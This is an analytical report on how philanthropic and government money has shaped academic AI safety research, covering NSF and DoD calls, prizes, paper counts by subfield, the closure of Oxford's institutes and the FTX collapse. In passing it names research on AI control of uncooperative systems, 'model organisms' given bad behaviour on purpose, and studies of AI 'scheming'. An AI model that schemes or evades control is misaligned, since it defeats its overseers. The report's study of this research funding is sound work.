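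*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines how the US Department of Defense words its calls for proposals. Widder and colleagues gathered 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023 and used search tools and text analysis to choose which to read closely. They found that even the calls for "basic research" steered applicants towards military uses. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for example, invited "blue sky" ideas but required a connection to long-term national security needs. Many calls also followed a pattern they call "one small problem", in which officials praise a method, point out that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and offer money to fix that.

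Officials also followed trends in academic research. Their funding calls emphasized control theory in the late 2000s, then network science, then AI, and techniques tended to appear in the calls shortly after academics had made them popular. Widder and colleagues call this "mutual enlistment". In 2017 and 2018, officials were still complaining of deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several calls barred it. Academics pursued it anyway, and within a few years it appeared throughout the department's calls.

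Widder and colleagues read calls for proposals, not the resulting awards or papers, and the calls on deep learning came from only a few programmes. So their work can't show how much research the department redirected. But if a funder that provides 29% of the money often has to follow the field, one that provides about 0.7% probably does too, except in subfields small enough that it is a major funder.

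### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

A small funder can also try to influence how a larger one spends, as Open Philanthropy did with its $5 million grant towards Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million NSF programme.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in February 2023. The call describes the programme as building on the "joint goals" of NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, says the announcement followed "a year of negotiation" and calls Open Philanthropy's support essential. The donors therefore seem to have helped shape the call, though neither document shows who drafted which part.

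Some passages in the call closely match the concerns of safety donors. It covered ways of "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models". The failures it listed included a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is roughly how alignment researchers describe their problem. NSF also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by raising a system's ordinary performance. Many safety donors worry that safety research can speed up AI progress, and the forum post highlighted this exclusion.

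NSF ran the peer review and chose the winners, so the donors, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, could influence what the call for proposals covered but not which professors won. They could observe the process and read reviews with the reviewers' names removed, and NSF promised to share information from the projects' yearly reports. The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

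The first round went to 11 projects and totalled $10.9 million, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*. None of the 11 summaries mentions human extinction, and at least five of the projects concern robots, vehicles, power grids or other autonomous systems. Researchers at the University of Virginia, for example, planned to test self-driving software in rare situations that might make it fail. Only two projects are clearly about generative AI. One, at Harvard, is meant to provide mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. The other, at UCLA and Illinois, covers bias and discrimination as well as alignment with human values.

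Most of this looks like research that specialists in robotics, control and formal verification might have proposed to NSF anyway. The call for proposals used language the donors liked, and academics seem to have responded largely by proposing work on the kinds of safety problem they already knew. Checking this would require comparing the winners' new papers with their earlier ones.

A critic could fairly count the whole $20 million as money the donors helped direct. If universities spend it over three years, counting it all would raise the middle estimate of safety grants to American university computing from $12.5 million to $17.5 million a year, and their share of funding from 0.7% to 1.0%. This is a generous estimate of the donors' influence, because NSF might have spent some of its $15 million on similar projects without Open Philanthropy.

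### Prizes, forums and career advice

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, sees the NSF programme as one part of a wider effort. In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described the $20 million as a way to pass safety work through traditional institutions. The 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues mostly covers other forms of influence. It identifies four activities that sustain the community and reinforce one another: career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

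A student might hear about AI risk from a campus group, look for jobs on the website of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, post research on a forum and enter it for a prize. Little of this requires a university grant. Ahmed told Overthink that volunteers do a lot of the work and that people build on each other's forum posts quickly, without peer review. But in the same interview, Ahmed said that these ideas would not have caught the public's attention without "hundreds of millions of dollars" in philanthropy.

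Prizes can be very cheap. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, held a contest on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. According to Longterm Wiki, the contest attracted 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal, while prizes of $50,000 and $100,000 went unclaimed. A contest entry is a much smaller commitment than a research project, though, and entrants need not be academics. *AI safety prizes*, a forum post from within the field, credits prizes with attracting new talent but warns that they can draw people away from more important work.

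There is better evidence that prizes in general can make a topic grow. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) examined more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines, comparing topics associated with a prize to similar topics without one. In the five to ten years after the prize, the topics with prizes produced 40% more papers and gained 37% more new scientists than the similar topics. Differences in funding did not explain the growth. But many well-known scientific prizes honour work that has already succeeded, and they carry a prestige that a new contest for an unsolved safety problem lacks.

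Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues while asserting that the culture they describe "drives much of today's research", which is a stronger claim than the ethnography supports. Their study explains how people enter the community and how its ideas spread, but it doesn't estimate how many academics would otherwise have worked on something else. By May 2025 Ahmed was presenting early results from a further interview study, according to UC Santa Cruz (2025). Interviews can reveal why people joined, but they are less useful for counting the academics who read the same forums and didn't change what they studied.

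### Testing for cheap influence

To test whether prizes, forums and advice changed academics' work, researchers need to compare similar people or topics with and without them. Myers's comparison of winners and losers is a good model because both groups wanted the money.

| Means of influence | Comparison | Result that would show influence |
|---|---|---|
| Prize contests | Academics who narrowly won and narrowly lost | Winners publish more on the topic in later years |
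| Choice of prize topic | Safety problems with a prize and similar ones without | Academic work grows faster on the problems with prizes |
| Career advice | Students who got advice and similar students whom advisers had no time to see | More of the advised students start doctorates on safety |
| Campus groups | Universities where groups began in different years | Theses on safety increase after each group begins |
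| Forums | New problems that forum users discussed widely and similar ones that they ignored | Academics take up the discussed problems more often, and cite the discussions |

A count of safety papers before and after a prize would also reflect the effect of ChatGPT's release, so the comparison has to be between people who were exposed to the same news, such as the prize's winners and losers. The prize probably made little difference if both groups turned to safety at the same rate, or if most of the academics who entered had already been publishing on the subject.

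*A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes that funding and research ["almost never arrive together"], so influences other than grants may also affect what academics study. The mismatch in timing isn't specific evidence for the influence of prizes or forums, since company research and public events could also produce it.

The organisers of contests, fellowships and advice schemes should have most of the records a test would need, including the names of the people they turned down, and academics' publications are public. The test would need to follow people for more than five years, because the effect of the NIH grants Myers studied had faded within five years.

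## Subfields where safety grants were a large share

Effective-altruist funders supplied roughly a third to a half of the money for AI alignment research at American universities in fiscal 2023, and perhaps more than half for AI governance. They supplied very little for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Interpretability research grew about as fast as safety research in general.

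| Subfield | Share around 2022–23 | Latest share | Money or papers first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | 36% to 54% | 10% to 40% | Money |
| Interpretability | No separate estimate | 1% to 10% | Papers |
| AI governance and policy | 37% to 93% | 5% to 27%, or more if CSET got new money | Money |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Too few grants to estimate | 24% to 47% of known grants | Papers, mostly from outside universities |
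| Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | Probably over half in 2018–2021 | Closed in 2024 | Papers |

Every row except the last is for American universities. These ranges are much rougher than the 0.7% estimate for academic AI as a whole, because no survey records what universities spend on any of these subjects. The estimates for alignment and interpretability assume that each subject's share of universities' AI research spending equals its share of AI papers.

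### Safety papers as a share of AI papers

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy paid to set up. ETO trained a model to find articles on AI safety, security and related concerns. *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research.

The latest data, for 2019 to 2024, imply that AI safety accounts for nearly 3% of AI research articles. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles and roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles in all. Both percentages are rounded, so the rise from 2% may be smaller than it looks.

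Most of the leading producers on ETO's list are universities, with Carnegie Mellon first and Tsinghua second. Safety articles with American authors grew by 66% over the period, those with Chinese authors by 365% and those with Indian authors by 1,481%. None of the university grants identified so far went to China or India, so effective-altruist money probably doesn't explain the growth there.

A second count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. It used a language model to classify 55,794 accepted papers from their titles and abstracts, leaving out work on fairness and ordinary reliability.

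| Count | Period | Safety papers | Share of AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| ETO, latest | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | About 3% |
| Three conferences | 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| Three conferences | 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |
| Three conferences | All years | 2,328 | 4.2% |

Safety has become part of mainstream machine learning, and researchers without ties to a known safety organisation, company laboratory or funder wrote most of the new papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. Only 120 of the 2,328 safety papers, about 5%, acknowledge Open Philanthropy, while 10 mention the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 mention the Future of Life Institute.

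These figures are lower bounds because the search covered a fixed list of organisations and could miss acknowledgments late in a paper. Authors also leave funders out, as they do with companies. Even if the true figure for Open Philanthropy were three times as high, about 85% of the papers would have received no money from it.

### A genealogy of money and papers

The 2026 genealogy of AI safety, compiled by one person, is the most detailed attempt to compare the timing of money and research. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, sorted into 18 research directions, and includes yearly counts of preprints that match certain keywords. The itemised grants total about $764 million.

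Interpretability preprints rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, although the dataset itemises only about $1 million in grants for the subject. Governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of publications.

The dataset has serious gaps. The $764 million comes from only 79 entries, some of which are a funder's total for a whole year, while Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists 189 grants for 2025 alone. The compiler also collected recent events far more thoroughly than older ones, so a rise in recorded events is partly due to more thorough searching.

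The preprint counts depend heavily on the search terms. Removing the bare word "interpretability" from one search cut the results severalfold, because it had matched many ordinary machine learning papers. The compiler also made a cleaner count that includes each safety preprint only once, and it rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025.

Classifying the grants by subfield is difficult too, and it can change whether funding appears to come before or after the papers. Redwood Research's grants from 2021 onwards are classified under AI control, the research on uncooperative systems that it is now known for. But Redwood did not have a formal research agenda on control until 2023. The classification therefore makes general support for a new organisation look like early funding for a subject it had not yet taken up.

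### AI alignment

Alignment grants to American universities came to about $6.9 million a year in the middle case for fiscal 2023, or $10.4 million with the allowance for missing grants. Papers on alignment, including those on oversight, deception and control, made up 1.25% of the conference papers. Applying that percentage to university spending on AI gives about $19 million for alignment, so effective-altruist funders paid for 36% to 54% of it. Their true share could well have been higher, because the 1.25% is an average over all years and alignment was less popular in 2023 than it is now.

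In the latest year, the identified alignment grants fell to about $4.1 million, or $8.3 million if all the missing grants were for alignment. Estimated spending on the subject was $21 million using the average share of papers and $42 million using the 2026 share, so the grants equaled 10% to 40% of spending. By then, the money from the April 2022 round had probably run out for many recipients, and many more academics had taken up the subject.

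The grants preceded the growth in safety papers. Open Philanthropy was funding Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, and it announced its April 2022 grant round about seven months before ChatGPT came out. Safety preprints then rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023, and more than doubled again in 2024. Given the usual lag between grants and papers, this timing fits the critics' account.

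The release of ChatGPT could explain the growth equally well. Much of the growth was in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they would rate highly. Preprints on RLHF and similar methods rose from 43 in 2022 to 1,777 in 2025. RLHF began as a safety technique, but companies now use it to make chatbots helpful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found that 39% of the safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were about improving human feedback, more than on any other subject. Academics therefore had plenty of reasons to work on RLHF even without a safety grant.

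The April 2022 grants probably enlarged the small group of academics who worked on alignment before it became popular. The grants are much less likely to have caused the later boom, because few safety papers list Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgments.

### Interpretability

Interpretability is the largest safety subject at the conferences, with 657 papers, or 1.2% of the total. That share implies university spending of about $20 million a year.

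The clearest university grant for interpretability went to David Bau at Northeastern and was worth about $0.3 million a year, or 1.4% of the total. If $2 million of the $12.5 million in safety grants to American computer scientists went to interpretability, the share would be 10%, still much lower than the share for alignment.

The $1 million in grants listed in the genealogy is certainly too low for interpretability as a whole. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $2.6 million to EleutherAI, a non-profit, for interpretability research. In the genealogy, interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict at the field's average rate. Adding the EleutherAI grant would reduce that figure to about 11 times, still well above the average rate.

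In interpretability, papers came before grants, and companies wrote many of the early ones. Chris Olah and colleagues published "Circuits", an influential series on the inner workings of image models, in 2020, and Anthropic researchers extended the approach to language models the next year. Delaney and colleagues found that interpretability made up 24% of the three companies' safety papers. They also note that it suits universities, since researchers can make progress on smaller models and publish their findings.

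Funders may have influenced the subject in ways that grant totals don't show. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the subject that tries to work out the exact computations inside a model. Transformer, a publication that Coefficient Giving funds, reports that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest in this branch "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, joked in 2024 about why academics had joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

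Interpretability received few grants, but its preprints still grew 9.5-fold between 2021 and 2025, slightly less than the 11-fold growth in all safety preprints. If grants had been the main cause of growth, interpretability should have grown much more slowly than safety research overall.

### AI governance and policy

These funders probably had their largest share in governance. CSET's founding grant and MIT's 2022 grant for research on AI trends were together worth $14.3 million to $17.6 million a year.

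Nobody records how much American universities spend on AI governance in total. In fiscal 2024, non-profits gave $119 million for political science, about 20% of spending on that subject, and $203 million for the survey's miscellaneous social sciences. If they paid for 15% of spending in the miscellaneous category, as in the social sciences generally, universities spent about $1.9 billion on the two categories combined. If 1% to 2% of that was for work on AI, the two grants would have supplied between 37% and 93% of the AI spending.

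The 1% to 2% figure is a guess, and it could be too low because law schools and computer science departments also study AI policy. But the funders' share would fall below 10% only if the guess were several times too low. After CSET's founding grant ran out, the share from the MIT grants alone would have been 5% to 27%.

Funding came before most of the research, since CSET did not exist until Open Philanthropy paid for it. The genealogy may exaggerate the delay between funding and research, though, because it counts publications on a preprint server that computer scientists use, while policy researchers tend to write reports, books and articles in law or political science journals. The conference data have the same bias, and only 26 of the 2,328 safety papers in them are about policy.

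The yearly governance series in the genealogy also seems to leave out CSET, since it lists only $1.5 million for 2020. Adding CSET's $11 million a year would bring governance funding to about $12.5 million in 2020 and $29 million in 2023. Funding would then have a little more than doubled, compared with twelvefold growth in the series without CSET.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether an AI system could, for example, carry out cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon. Only 55 conference papers cover these tests, so known grants give a better estimate of funding than the number of papers does.

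Open Philanthropy's grants to seven American universities for tests of what AI can do total about $7.7 million, or $1.9 million to $3.8 million a year if they run for two to four years. Some of these tests, such as those on legal work, are only loosely related to danger. Schmidt Sciences' safety programme is worth $3.3 million to $5 million a year, and the company-backed AI Safety Fund adds perhaps $1 million a year at universities. Open Philanthropy's share of the known funding is therefore 24% to 47%, though including federal grants would lower it.

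The genealogy lists almost no itemised funding for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million since. Roughly two-thirds of the $97 million comes from counting the entire budgets of the Canadian and Australian safety institutes and the EU's AI Office, which also do many other things. The genealogy lists only $1.5 million in evaluation funding from Open Philanthropy, less than half of the funder's $3.39 million grant to Berkeley for tests of AI cyberattacks.

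Non-profits and companies developed this kind of testing before most academics became involved. The organisation now called METR began testing models for dangerous abilities in 2022, and the British and American governments set up safety institutes in 2023. The largest university grants date from June 2025. Safety donors were helping academics join an existing field, although donors in the same circle had also helped build the non-profits that started it.

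### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Its researchers worked on human extinction, AI risk and other large questions about the future. Campos and Schiff credit it with shaping many of the concepts that safety researchers still use. They also report criticism that few of its members had a background in technical AI research.

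In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13.4 million over three years for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). It had committed $12.25 million of this, or about $4.1 million a year, for work on AI, pandemics and other risks. The rest depended on whether FHI could hire enough people. FHI's earlier funders included Elon Musk and the European Research Council, according to 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*. Open Philanthropy supplied most of FHI's outside money unless other funders together gave more than about $4 million a year.

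Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, according to FHI's own account. The freeze presumably made it hard to claim the money that depended on hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, which led FHI to close on 16 April 2024.

Anders Sandberg, a former senior research fellow, wrote FHI's final report and warned that it would not be unbiased. He complained of "a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy", according to Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*. He also admitted in the report that FHI might have survived had it put more effort into university politics and faculty relations, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate but his institute couldn't survive*. The faculty's reasons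 for the freeze have never become public, according to *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, so Sandberg's account is only one side of the dispute.

FHI had a willing donor with a great deal of money, but its host department could still stop it from hiring. This suggests that funding a university institute does not necessarily give a donor control of the university. Some of the work continued elsewhere, for example at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy kept funding after the centre left Oxford.

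A second Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), closed in 2025. Its *History of GPI* describes seven years of research in philosophy, economics and psychology on how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy had given GPI £2.4 million in two grants for operating costs, partly through a charity outside the university. GPI's subject was much broader than AI, but its closure left Oxford without either of the institutes most closely associated with effective altruism.

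### The end of the FTX grants

The FTX Future Fund is a better test of what happens when money stops. It had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). At least 20 researchers at leading universities, including Cornell and Princeton, had received grants. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary, the same investigation found more than $13 million in funding for projects linked to universities.

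The $13 million is about 10% of the fund's spending. It is close to the $14 million allowed for in the high case for fiscal 2023, but it covers every subject the fund supported.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff resigned and said they would probably be unable to honour their commitments. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, dropped out after losing FTX funding. Other academics worried they would have to repay money they had already received, because prosecutors accused Sam Bankman-Fried of stealing from customers. Some grant recipients did have to give money back.

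Losing a grant like this can end a student's research career. The effect on the field as a whole seems to have been small, since safety preprints more than doubled the following year. This doesn't prove that grants were unimportant. FTX had been giving for less than a year, so few laboratories had come to depend on it. Other donors kept giving, and ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the collapse. A sudden withdrawal by Open Philanthropy would have tested the field's dependence on grants much more severely.

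### Government money since 2023

Government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, according to the genealogy's compiler. It probably was larger for a year or two, but it no longer was by 2025.

The compiler counts $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and its Alignment Project, $74 million for a programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and $36.5 million for Canada's safety institute. Most of these are multi-year budgets. In 2023, the British government's £100 million (about $125 million) exceeded the roughly $80 million that the three largest philanthropic funders gave that year.

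Annual figures give a fairer comparison for later years. UK AISI has £66 million a year (about $83 million at the exchange rate used in the genealogy). Canada's institute has C$50 million over five years, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. If ARIA spreads its £59 million over four years, the three budgets total about $108 million a year.

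| Year | UK AISI, ARIA and Canada | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $108 million or less | $168 million |
| 2025 | About $108 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | About $108 million | Over $1 billion expected |

The right-hand column shows commitments rather than annual payments. If the grants last three years, those from 2024 and 2025 alone would have paid out $173 million in 2025, still well above the government figure. For 2024, the grant payments and government funding are too close to tell which was larger. The genealogy ends in June 2026, before Coefficient Giving published its totals, so its compiler could not have made this comparison.

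Little of the government money goes directly to academics. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) employs more than 100 technical staff and does much of its research itself. Its grants include 20, worth up to £200,000 each, for protecting infrastructure and public systems from AI failures, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. The UK government also announced a £5 million fund for outside research on AI security.

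The Alignment Project is larger. If universities win two-thirds of its £27 million and spend it over two years, that is about $11 million a year, similar to the estimates for Open Philanthropy's university grants. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy gave only about $12 million to all recipients for technical alignment and oversight in 2024, so this one programme could rival the largest donor in alignment.

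But some of the project's money is private. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the backers include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which is on the wide list of effective-altruist funders. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) put in C$1 million from Canada's safety programme, so adding the British and Canadian budgets together counts that sum twice. People also move between the two kinds of funder. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads the Coefficient Giving grantee Resolution, was UK AISI's chief scientist when the project began.

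Governments also define safety differently. In 2025, CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects, out of C$27 million it had received for safety research (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). The projects include work on disinformation and companion chatbots. The programme's directors said they would start with known risks rather than the possibility of human extinction (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). Much of this money wouldn't count under a strict definition of safety grants.

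ARIA's programme set out to give mathematical guarantees that AI systems are safe. Nine British teams received funding to work on its applications, and Oxford researchers lead two of the projects, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The agency later cancelled a planned second phase and turned towards cybersecurity because AI had advanced faster than it expected, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Academics who had planned to apply for that phase now need another project or funder, as they would if a private donor had changed its plans.

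### Research outside universities

Some people in the field worry that safety research developed outside universities and changed them too little, which is the opposite of what the critics allege. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

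Safety researchers therefore built their own training programmes, forums and non-profits. One advantage is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI.

The drawback is less outside criticism. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore their conferences and rediscover existing methods. Other researchers compared studies of "scheming" by AI systems to the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into what the animals did. A small community whose members share friends, offices and funders may be slow to notice such mistakes.

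AI control is the best example of this separation. Redwood received about $32 million from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund between 2021 and 2023, and it became the leading organisation in the subject. By 2026 the three main conferences had accepted nine papers on control and five on "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately give bad behaviour in order to study it. The count leaves out preprints and workshop papers, where academics may also be working on these subjects. But if donors could easily redirect universities by spending heavily on a new subject, universities should have produced more work on control.

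Academic research and safety research are now becoming less separate from both sides. Saphra describes safety as a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS, a training programme outside the universities that depends on effective-altruist donors, have risen about 20-fold in three years. MATS led 48 of the safety papers at the conferences, more than any other organisation in the count, so some of the money that bypassed universities has reached academic research through the people MATS trained.
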